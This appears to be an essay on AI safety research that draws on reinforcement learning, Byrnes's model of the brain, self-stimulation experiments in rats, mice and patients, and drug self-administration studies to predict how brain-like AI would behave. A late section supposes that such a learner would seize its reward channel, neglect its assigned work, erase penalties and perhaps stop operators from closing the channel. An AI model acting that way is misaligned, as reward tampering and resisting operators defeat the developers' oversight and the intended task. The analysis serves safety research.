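# Addiction, approval-seeking and goal drift in humans and animals as evidence about brain-like AI

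## How brains and machines learn what to want

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal that scores outcomes. A child who touches a hot stove and never does it again has learned this way, and so has a computer program that gets better at a video game by collecting points. Some researchers expect a future AI to learn much more like humans do. This hypothetical *brain-like AGI* (artificial general intelligence) would be about as broadly capable as an adult human. It would use the brain's main learning and planning principles, and programmers would choose its training signal.

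If these researchers are right about the brain, billions of learners of roughly the same design already exist, and some of them go wrong in well-documented ways. Rats press levers for electrical stimulation of the brain. People take drugs, chase approval, and keep up habits long after they stop being rewarding. Such cases might predict the behavior of the *engineered learner*, a capable, designed, model-based reinforcement learner that keeps learning while in use. *Transfer* is the degree to which a finding about animals or humans holds for that machine.

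### Reward, learned value and surprise

*Reward* is the signal, built in by evolution or by programmers, that trains a learner. It is distinct from pleasure and from what the learner wants. The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much reward each situation yields. A rat gets a large reward from sugar when it is hungry and a negative reward from a shock, while a chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Learned value* is the learner's acquired estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring, and the learner uses this estimate to choose.

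Learned value changes through surprise. In temporal-difference learning, the standard rule, a learner passes from a situation s to the next situation s′ and collects some reward r on the way. It then computes a *reward prediction error*, the difference between what it got and what it expected, and shifts its estimate by a fraction of that error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the learned value of the situation the learner just left, and δ is the error. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than sooner ones, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The sum r + γV(s′) is a slightly better-informed guess than V(s) because it includes one step of real experience.

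The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. Let the cheese be worth 1, set α to ½ and γ to 1, treat the value of whatever follows the cheese as zero, and withhold the cheese on the third trial:

| Trial | Reward | V(sound) before | Error δ | V(sound) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
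| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | 0.375 |

Suppose a click begins to precede the sound after the second trial. The step from click to sound brings no cheese, but the error is still 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, so the click gains a value of 0.375. Value spreads backward in this way from food to the signals that predict it, which is roughly how people can come to value banknotes, even though banknotes don't directly satisfy a need.

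The brain seems to contain something like δ. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* recounts the 1997 work that made the idea famous. Researchers recorded from monkey midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The monkeys were learning that a flash of light came before a bit of apple or juice. At first the neurons fired in response to the food or juice but not the light. After training they fired at the light, and their activity dipped if the reward didn't follow, like the negative error in the mouse's third trial.

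The rule changes V only when there is an error, so a value learned in one setting can keep guiding behavior in another where the reward no longer follows, until new experience corrects it. *Goal drift* is the separation of an individual's learned goals from the reward that first produced them.

### Learners that plan

A mouse could learn by the update above without knowing why cheese follows sounds. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide reinforcement learning into two families. A *model-free* learner, like this mouse, estimates values or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly from interacting with the environment. A *model-based* learner first builds a model of the environment that predicts what an action will lead to and what reward it will bring, and then plans with that model.

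People plainly use both model-free and model-based learning. If a commuter's usual bridge closes, a purely model-free commuter has to drive up to the barrier, probably several times, before the old route loses its appeal. A model-based commuter can read about the closure, imagine the drive, and take the tunnel instead.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built at DeepMind, is a good example of a planner because it has few parts. One learned function turns past observations, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into an internal state. A second takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the next internal state and the reward. A third takes an internal state and returns a policy (which moves look promising) and a value (how much reward lies further ahead). To choose a move, MuZero simulates sequences of actions, scores each by the predicted rewards along the way plus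 the estimated value at the end, and focuses on the sequences that look good. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

Then it acts, and the real reward arrives. Training pushes the predicted reward toward the observed one. In Atari games it pushes the predicted value toward

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where the u's are the next n rewards the program actually observed and ν is the search's own estimate of everything after that. This is the temporal-difference idea again, stretched from one step to n.

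MuZero's search uses predicted rewards, not real ones, so an option that it wrongly scores as poor may stay untried even if it would have brought a large reward. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, a predecessor with the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi, and it beat the best earlier model-free program in 42 of 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that the trained program played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to choosing by policy alone. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search, which would give MuZero something like a habit alongside its planning.

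*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the main components of a Dreamer agent: a world model that generates imaginary sequences of events, a critic that estimates the value of states, and an actor that learns to select actions. The world model also predicts rewards and reconstructs what the agent observes. MuZero's model does not reconstruct observations. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it learns only the quantities that matter for planning. MuZero also searches when it chooses an action, whereas Dreamer does most of its imagining in advance, to train the actor.

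*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third version of Dreamer outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It also reports that Dreamer learned from scratch to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes a long chain of preparatory steps. Dreamer's successor, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), collected diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned from recordings and then practised inside its own world model, so an agent of this kind can choose a course of action that it has never itself tried.

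In the textbook account, an ideal reinforcement learner maximizes the expected discounted sum of reward, so reward is both the agent's training signal and its goal. De Font-Reaulx thinks that in natural agents the signal is used for training but isn't the goal. If it were the goal, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal. This is *wireheading*, obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal itself instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. People tend to regard it as pathological and can resist it on reflection. He proposes that a reward signal is evidence about what is worth having, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. A person who knows that a signal is artificial can then discount it, as they would an optical illusion.

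The idea is attractive, but it describes a rational agent. Whether real brains do this discounting is an empirical question, and addiction is relevant evidence. De Font-Reaulx also concedes that the learner's values may not converge on the target at all if the signal misleads systematically, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness.

### Byrnes's model of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes the brain as running a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for computers. He argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts he has revised through 2026, that the brain's reward function centers on the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures at its base.

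The third post, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain by which parts learn from scratch, starting with useless output and improving only through experience. Byrnes puts more than 90% of the brain's volume in this class, including the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and calls it the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Evolution wired the Steering Subsystem in advance to run reflexes and to send the Learning Subsystem its training signals. Those signals are why a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel behavior and a human's learns human behavior, even though the two learning algorithms are broadly alike.

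In machine-learning terms this is an actor-critic design, in which an actor proposes actions and a critic estimates their value. The cortex is roughly the actor and the world model together, and part of the striatum is the critic. Suppose a person thinks of phoning a friend. The striatum estimates how good the thought is, and the Steering Subsystem either accepts that estimate or overrides it, using its own information about pain, hunger, taste and the like. If the resulting value is good, the thought persists and can start moving muscles, and if it is bad, another thought replaces it.

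Genes lay down the brain's innate circuitry, so it is unclear how that circuitry could respond to something as modern as a phone call. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of someone who feels shame after blundering in front of a scientist they admire, even though the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to forecast a single innate reaction, such as crying, goosebumps or flight, from activity in the cortex, and the innate circuitry responds to the forecasts instead of the concepts. In his account, reward in the brain therefore depends partly on what the animal is thinking, whereas reward in MuZero depends only on what happens in the game.

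Byrnes concludes that all human desires, including compassion and the love of justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function. He gives several arguments in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his notes on the 2026 revision. If programmers set MuZero's reward to zero everywhere, it would make random moves forever and never develop a commitment to any cause. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as they have found cells that control aggression. And a cortex that only predicted its inputs would contain facts but no preferences. The MuZero argument shows that something has to supply the values, but not that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply all of them. The rodent findings support Byrnes's conclusion, but they concern behaviors much simpler than a hunger strike.

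For machines, the important part is what Byrnes calls the reward function slot, the place in the source code where programmers can put whatever they like. He sorts the possible contents into three groups. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for a learner to become intelligent, so he expects machines to have them too. The social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness are not necessary, since some highly capable people seem to lack several of them. He expects builders to omit these instincts unless someone works out how they operate and persuades the builders to include them. The third group is everything else a programmer might choose, such as a drive to invent a better solar cell, which has no precedent in any animal. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post, adds that builders will leave out any components they can to make their jobs easier. Byrnes therefore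 expects, by default, a machine that learns the way a brain does but has radically nonhuman motives.

### Disputes over the neuroscience

Byrnes lists the people who would reject his division of the brain. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the mind has evolved modules specialized for particular problems, and would not accept that the cortex starts from nothing. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as a kind of probabilistic program would not accept it either, nor would those who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" and picture the newborn cortex as a network that evolution has already partly trained. Byrnes counts computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly on his side and, with reservations, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George.

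The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the view that evolution put its detailed instructions there, but it is weak evidence about the cortex, because regions that control hormones, temperature and reflexes might need many cell types for those jobs alone. If the modularists are right, some of what people want reflects content that evolution placed in the cortex, and a machine that learned from scratch would lack that content.

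A separate dispute concerns dopamine. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to associate a quarter-second tone with a drop of sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, 600 seconds apart. The 600-second group learned after 8.8 trials on average and the 60-second group after 94, but both took the same total training time. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 3.6 trials in the 600-second group and 36 in the 60-second group.

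The temporal-difference rule does not link the learning rate α to the time between rewards. Adding that link by hand would let the rule describe the result but not explain it. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which a reward triggers a search backward through memory for what came before it.

Defenders of the standard account also have new results. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes mouse experiments from Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard. When the researchers stimulated one type of neuron in the striatum, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then, after a short delay, fell quiet. This happened even in untrained mice. The delayed inhibition in effect subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, which is close to the V(s′) − V(s) in the formula. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks the work supports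 the prediction-error account. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the main rival model and is one of Burke's co-authors, replies that it does not completely rule out his model.

Namboodiri's rival model does not fit the results in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). Mice in that study licked less in response to a cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank, when extra rewards came unannounced. Neither response changed when the extra rewards had their own cue. Temporal-difference models fit this pattern, but only with a suitable assumption about how mice represent the time between trials. Namboodiri objects to that sort of freedom in The Transmitter's article, where he warns that a prediction-error model could be made to fit any data.

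Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that a dopamine burst prompts an animal to respond immediately, in addition to updating learned value for the future. If so, a drug that raises dopamine might affect behavior directly as well as through learning.

These researchers all accept that animals learn what leads to reward and act on what they have learned, but they disagree about the algorithm. The uncertainty is only about animals, because an engineered learner's programmers would have written in something like the temporal-difference rule, whichever algorithm animals use. Conclusions from animals are fairly safe to apply to AI if they require only a learned value distinct from reward, but not if they require dopamine to be exactly δ.

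### Are humans good evidence at all?

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, were neglecting their best data, which is how people come to care about things. Researchers had spent years on abstract puzzles, such as how to specify a machine that cares about diamonds, with little reason to think their formal framing was right. Some people already care about diamonds, so there is a true causal explanation of how they came to care, even if no one knows it yet. The same is true of people who care about their families, or about animals that can't repay them. No gene encodes a particular child, yet fairly crude innate rewards, together with experience, reliably produce parents who love their own. Turner and Pope wanted to understand this process step by step, and hoped to use the same principles deliberately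 in AI.

Critics replied that human kindness evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce. They argued that nobody will put a machine through that history and that designers have no reason to copy its results. Some added that people behave well partly because they live among others of similar strength, which a very powerful machine would not. They also said that many researchers had already studied the human mechanisms and judged that they would not carry over to machines.

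Turner answered that natural selection explains how a learning process came to exist but not how it runs. Aircraft designers learned from birds without subjecting their machines to natural selection. This seems right, but the critics are also right on a narrower point. By Byrnes's own account, designers would copy the learning process but leave out much of the reward function, and human kindness may depend heavily on the part they leave out. The Asterisk essay also notes that Byrnes's model of the brain would have little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, without continual learning or an explicit world model.

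So evidence from humans and animals is useful when it links a want to the kind of learner, reward function and surroundings that produced it. Whether a finding transfers to brain-like AI depends on the answers to four questions.

Whether a human or animal behavior is evidence about a brain-like AI depends on whether the AI shares the mechanism behind it. The AI would have learned value, prediction error and planning, so a behavior that needs only these could also appear in it. If a behavior depends on a molecule fitting a receptor, we can use it to predict what the AI will do only if the software has some counterpart to that process.

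A rat can stimulate its own reward circuitry only after a surgeon has implanted an electrode, but a program might be able to reach the computer memory that holds its reward. Researchers have already built simple software agents that can do the equivalent.

The behavior may depend on something only animals have, such as hunger, withdrawal sickness or fatigue. It may also depend on social instincts. If builders leave those out, the machine would lack some human weaknesses and some human restraints.

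A behavior's value as evidence about AI depends on how common it was and under what conditions it occurred. It supports a forecast if nearly every subject did it in ordinary surroundings, but a warning at most if only a few did it, after months in a bare cage or on a high dose. Rarity is less reassuring in machines than in people, because a company can run many copies of one trained system, and the copies would all start with the same quirk.

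## Rats and people who stimulate their own brains

An electrode in the right part of the brain lets an animal get reward without taking a drug and without food, sex or anything else that the reward evolved to encourage. This is the closest thing in biology to a program that writes a high number into its own reward memory.

### The first rats

James Olds and Peter Milner came across the effect at McGill University in 1953. Olds had planned instead to explore a midbrain system that controls sleep, according to his popular account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999) says that he put a rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second trains of current into its brain. The rat kept going back to the spot where it had last received the current. Nobody confirmed exactly where the electrode's tip lay, but *The Convergence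 Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* mentions an X-ray that put it in or near the septal area, deep in the forebrain.

In an experiment published in 1954, Olds and Milner put rats in a box with a large lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes two days of testing, with acquisition periods when pressing the lever delivered a brief pulse and extinction periods when it did nothing. A rat that pressed far more during acquisition was evidently pressing to get the pulse, not just bumping into the lever.

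Whether the rats found the stimulation rewarding depended on where the electrode was. According to a student's summary on the website Coggle, seven of the 15 rats did. Their electrodes were in the septal area, the cingulate cortex or a bundle of fibers called the mammillothalamic tract, and the effect was strongest in the septal area. The other eight rats also received stimulation but did not work for more.

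Olds's first rat pressed the lever about 700 times an hour. Later rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour, and some continued for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook illustration that cites Olds's 1956 article. Mapping studies in the following decade found that rats pressed especially vigorously for stimulation along the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway of nerve fibers that runs through the hypothalamus.

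The evidence that rats will starve for brain stimulation is narrower than people often suppose. In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats could get food only by pressing a lever during one short session a day. The researchers then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation during the same session. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the session stimulating themselves, to the point of starvation, while rats with septal electrodes still ate enough to live. The schedule forced the rats to choose because time at one lever left less time for the other. A rat with food in its cage all day could have done both.

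The difference between the two sites may have to do with hunger. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that ate when the experimenters stimulated its hypothalamus also pressed a lever at a high rate to stimulate the same place. Depriving these animals of food often made them press much more. A hungry rat with a wire there might find the lever more attractive as it starved, when it most needed to leave. Rats can also prefer stimulation to water, according to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*. The review also describes a "priming effect", in which a recent dose of stimulation makes a rat work harder for the next.

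### What people did and what they said

Before Olds and Milner made their discovery, Robert Heath, who ran the psychiatry department at Tulane University, had put electrodes into the brains of patients with schizophrenia. Some of them found the stimulation pleasant. Baumeister recounts in *Serendipity and the cerebral localization of pleasure* (2006) that Heath missed the importance of this, partly because he already had a theory about the cause of schizophrenia and was looking for something else.

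Heath later let patients press the buttons themselves. His *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two of these patients and mainly concludes that people will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One man's favorite button stimulated his thalamus and made him irritable. He kept pressing it because he felt he was about to recover a memory, but he never quite did. Rats can't explain why they press, and an observer who saw only this man's presses would have assumed he was enjoying himself.

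In 1970, Heath tried to change the sexual orientation of his most notorious patient, a gay man known as B-19. American psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation", according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. In one three-hour session, B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times, according to *Dr Robert Heath*, a page from the advocacy group BLTC. That is about 500 presses an hour, somewhat slower than Olds's first rat. The same page quotes a description of "almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" and reports that the staff had to disconnect him.

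The euphoria was described by an observer who had a stake in the result. A psychiatric patient whose doctor is also the experimenter can't easily refuse, or contradict the doctor about how he feels. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that press and professional accounts were almost uniformly admiring for nearly twenty years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s. The count of presses is better evidence than the reported feelings, but it comes from one man in one session.

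*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a later case, a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself and discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

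The stimulation does not seem to have made her happy. She had frequent attacks of anxiety and spells of feeling detached from herself, and she became almost completely inactive. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. So she still had some other goals. She could see what the device was doing to her and take a sensible step against it, although that step depended on other people.

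Portenoy and colleagues conclude that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case is enough to establish that, but not to estimate how often it happens among people with implants. Mind Hacks also mentions a similar case, a man described in a 2005 report, but doctors write up such patients because they are unusual, so a second report doesn't show how common the addiction is.

Researchers have also changed their interpretation of the rats' behavior, which they first attributed to pleasure. *Seeking motivation and reward* notes that the same stimulation makes animals run forward, sniff, and work harder for other rewards, which looks more like searching than enjoyment. The difference between wanting something and liking it is easier to study with drugs. This distinction is convenient for predicting a machine's behavior, because the prediction doesn't have to depend on whether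 the machine enjoys anything.

### Mice with a laser

An electrode excites whatever nerve fibers are near it. Drugs are also imprecise: cocaine, for example, raises serotonin and norepinephrine along with dopamine, so a rat's craving for cocaine could in principle have little to do with its reward signal. Optogenetics avoids both problems. Researchers use a virus to make one type of neuron sensitive to light, then activate those neurons with laser light delivered through an optical fiber in the brain.

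In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) let mice use a laser to stimulate dopamine neurons in their own midbrains. Pressing a lever turned on a flashing light and, five seconds later, the laser. A mouse could earn up to 80 stimulations in a two-hour session, and within 12 days the animals were taking all 80 in less than an hour. Control mice whose dopamine neurons did not respond to light lost interest. A month after their last session, mice that had learned to stimulate themselves still pressed the lever many times for the flashing light alone, much as a former drug user might respond to the sight of a syringe.

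The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a half-second electric shock to the feet, delivered after a new warning signal. Of 34 mice, 23 kept stimulating themselves almost as much as before, ten cut back by more than 80%, and one fell in between. A shock of the same strength stopped most mice from taking cocaine, and no mouse fully persisted in seeking sugar.

The sugar result is weaker than it looks because Pascoli and colleagues chose a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar, and these mice had as much ordinary food as they wanted. A starving mouse might well have put up with the shock. The comparison with cocaine is more informative. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, a later experiment with 35 mice, found almost the same share of persistent cocaine users.

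In these experiments the shock came when the animal was about to get its reward. Harada, Pascoli and colleagues (2021), in *Corticostriatal Activity Driving Compulsive Reward Seeking*, moved the shock earlier. Their mice had to work at one lever for an unpredictable interval, typically about a minute, before a second lever appeared that triggered the laser. In 30% of trials they got a shock at the end of the first stage and no laser. Most mice persisted. Hennig and colleagues argue that a burst of dopamine may prompt an animal to act immediately, but a mouse that works for a minute between bursts is doing more than reacting to the last one.

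Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar laser method in a different laboratory and found lower shares (*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*).

| Experiment | What the mice worked for | Mice that persisted despite shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoli and colleagues | Laser | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Harada and colleagues | Laser, after a stage of seeking | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
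| Yang and colleagues, two groups | Laser | 6 of 20 (30%) and 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues | Cocaine | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* | Cocaine | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues | Sugar | 0 of 13 |

A dopamine signal is enough to produce relapse and persistence despite punishment, without any of a drug's other effects. It may even be more potent without them. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that cocaine's actions on other systems might make it less addictive.

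### The mice that stopped

Between about a third and 70% of the mice gave up the laser to avoid a mild shock, which counts against the idea that any animal with access to its reward signal will pursue it whatever the consequences. The mice that gave it up had learned what the lever did and had taken plenty of stimulation. They were also as keen on it as the mice that persisted, since both groups stopped at about the same point when the number of presses required for each stimulation kept rising. Tests with hot water or a hot plate found no difference in the two groups' sensitivity to pain.

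The temporal-difference rule makes their behavior more surprising. The error from cheese shrinks as a mouse comes to expect it. But if dopamine carries the error itself, then a laser on dopamine neurons forces an error of, say, 1 on every press, however well the mouse expects it:

V(lever) ← V(lever) + α × 1

With α at ½, the lever's value would be 5 after ten presses and 50 after a hundred, and it would keep rising. Pascoli's mice had up to 960 stimulations in training. If each stimulation had added to the lever's value like this, a weak shock should not have deterred any of the mice.

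Other results also suggest a limit. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice did not tire of the laser the way they tire of food, which fits the runaway account. But when the researchers changed the number of presses needed for a stimulation, the mice changed their pace, as if to keep the stimulation at a certain rate rather than get as much as possible. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, found that mice soon pressed less when pressing no longer turned on the laser. Either something in the brain stops the value from growing, or dopamine is not exactly δ.

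Researchers only partly understand why some mice persist. Pascoli and colleagues found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, were more excitable in persistent mice. Mice that received the same shocks without control over the lever did not show this increase, so the shocks alone did not cause it. The researchers then gave 16 other mice a treatment that quieted this region. Only five persisted during the treatment, but 14 persisted six days later without it.

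A follow-up by the same group traced the difference to the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) reports that about 60% of the mice persisted and that these connections were stronger in them. Strengthening the connections made mice that had quit start again, weakening them had the opposite effect, and both changes lasted six days. This is good evidence about what maintains the behavior, but it doesn't explain why the connections strengthened in some mice and not others after nearly identical training. Nature News suggests that the circuits may have differed beforehand. The difference might also partly develop during training, since Pascoli and colleagues noticed in 2015 that the persistent mice became more impatient as they trained, pressing uselessly in the five seconds before the laser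 came on.

Yang and colleagues found that the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals respond to threats, reacted less to the shock in persistent mice. Quieting it raised the number that persisted from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20, and activating it in another group lowered the number from 12 of 24 to 7. Unlike Harada and colleagues, they found that the persistent mice had been taking more stimulation before the shocks began, so how much a mouse has already taken may affect whether it persists.

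The colliculus result fits Byrnes's picture of the brain rather well, since he counts structures like the colliculus as part of the Steering Subsystem, which can overrule a plan. On that reading, the mice that stopped did so because a second innate signal, which the laser did not affect, was strong enough in them to outweigh the laser's effect, rather than because they had better goals or more insight.

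Researchers disagree about whether persistence reflects planning or habit. Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020) describe both views in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*. In one, the orbitofrontal cortex directs the animal to pursue its goal too hard. In the other, habit has taken over and the prefrontal cortex has lost control of it. They suggest that the first may apply more to taking a drug and the second to seeking it. But when Harada and colleagues punished seeking, they found stronger connections only in the orbitofrontal pathway. The pathway from the motor cortex, which researchers associate with habit, looked the same in both groups. This somewhat favors the planning view and makes the mice more relevant to a machine that plans.

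### A machine that has found its reward channel

Suppose an engineered learner has discovered that it can write to the memory holding its reward, and has done so a few times. It learns values from reward as the animals do, so a planner like MuZero would start to predict the maximum reward for any plan that ends in writing to that memory. The value of such a plan need not grow without limit, as it does in the laser calculation, because the program would be changing the reward r and not the prediction error δ. If the largest reward it can write is 1 per step, the value of writing it forever settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Doing the intended task for 0.1 per step would be worth only 10, so the learner would choose to write its own reward even though the value of doing so is finite.

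The experiments are weak evidence about whether a brain-like AI would find the reward channel on its own. Surgeons installed the wires, Olds gave the first rat its pulses by hand, and the mice were tested in a box with little to do except press the lever. A person who knew what the lever did might choose never to press it. Portenoy's patient, who tampered with the device to get more stimulation, is the closest precedent for what an AI that can plan might do once it has the channel. A capable machine could go further and try to stop its operators from closing the channel.

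A machine would lack several of the things that drove or restrained these animals. It would have no hunger to make the reward channel more attractive, as hunger may have done for the rats with hypothalamic electrodes, and no fatigue to interrupt it. Pain is a larger difference, because a foot shock reaches a mouse by a route that the laser does not affect, whereas many artificial learners receive penalties and rewards through the same number. A machine that could overwrite that number could also erase its punishment. The mice that stopped therefore give little reason for optimism about machines, unless programmers build in a separate signal that can veto the machine's plans and that the machine can't alter.

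A learner in this position would very probably return to its reward channel, since nearly every animal with a well-placed wire or fiber did. It would probably also neglect its assigned work when the two competed for time. The evidence that it would accept serious damage to itself is much weaker, because it comes from mild shocks, a few human cases and a feeding schedule that made rats choose between food and stimulation. Learners would also vary in ways that nobody could predict from their design. Pascoli's mice split into two groups even though they were genetically similar and had the same training. A developer who found that one trained system left its reward channel alone would therefore have learned about that system and its copies, but not much about the next training run.

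## Animals and people who take addictive drugs

Very few people have had an electrode in the brain, but more than a billion drink alcohol or smoke. Drug use is therefore the best evidence on how often a learner loses control over its use of an artificial source of reward after finding one.

### How rats take drugs in the laboratory

In a self-administration experiment, researchers run a thin tube into a rat's vein and connect it to a pump that the rat can operate. The routine in *Sugar Overconsumption during Adolescence Selectively Alters Motivation and Reward Function* is fairly typical. One press on a lever delivered 250 micrograms of cocaine over three seconds. A light then came on for 20 seconds, during which further presses had no effect. Sessions lasted two hours a day. A second lever did nothing, so the researchers could check that the rats were pressing to get the drug.

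In *Toxicity Associated with Long-Term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-Administration in the Rat*, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise (1985) let rats take heroin or cocaine at any hour for 30 days. The heroin rats took the drug steadily, and the amount rose gradually over the first two weeks. The cocaine rats binged, stopped briefly and binged again. *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, a newspaper report from the time, quotes the researchers as saying that the heroin rats kept their weight and groomed themselves, while the cocaine rats tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight. By the end, 90% of the cocaine rats and 36% of the heroin rats had died.

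The difference in survival between the cocaine and heroin rats probably has more to do with what cocaine does to a body than with how much the rats wanted it. Cocaine suppresses appetite and sleep and can cause seizures. The heroin rats had the same free access to their drug, and most of them survived in good condition. The 90% figure therefore does not prove, as people often claim, that an animal with free access to a drug will choose it over life.

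Most experiments ration the drug, and under rationing many rats never appear addicted. Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004), in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, gave rats cocaine for about three months, then ran three tests modeled on the criteria doctors use for people. They measured whether a rat kept trying to get cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how many responses it would make for one dose before giving up, and whether it continued when the dose came with a shock. Of 58 rats, 17% met all three criteria and 41% met none. The French newsletter RTFlash compares the 17% with a figure of 15% for people who use cocaine, and reports that the behavior emerged only between the second and third months.

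The match with humans is partly a coincidence of how the rats were scored. A rat met a criterion if it scored in roughly the top third of the group, and fewer rats would have counted as addicted under a stricter cut-off. But if the three tests were unrelated, only about 4% of the rats (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓) would have met all three criteria. The actual figure was 17%, which suggests that a minority of rats had a general problem with cocaine. These rats were also much more likely to relapse after a period without it.

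### Rats with something else to choose

In most of these experiments a rat can only take the drug or do nothing, as the review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* points out. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers. One delivered cocaine and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day a rat sampled each lever twice, so that it knew what they did, and then chose one lever or the other eight times, at ten-minute intervals.

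Overall, 94% of the rats preferred the saccharin. The 43 rats in the main group, which had never tried either reward before, chose it more often from the second day.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the result. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and the rats still chose saccharin. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds made it only slightly less popular, and quadrupling the work required for both rewards made it more popular. The strongest evidence came from 11 rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. Their daily intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams, an escalation that is supposed to be a mark of addiction, but none of them preferred cocaine to saccharin.

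This is hard to reconcile with another standard measurement. In a progressive-ratio test, the first dose requires one press, the second two, the third four and so on, until the rat gives up. The neuroscientist David Redish reports in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) that rats generally press more times for cocaine than for saccharin in this test. So rats value cocaine more than saccharin when they work for one thing at a time, but less when they choose between the two. Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision systems, probably habit in the progressive-ratio test and planning in the choice test, and that these systems assign different values to cocaine. If so, the choice test is better evidence about a machine that compares plans.

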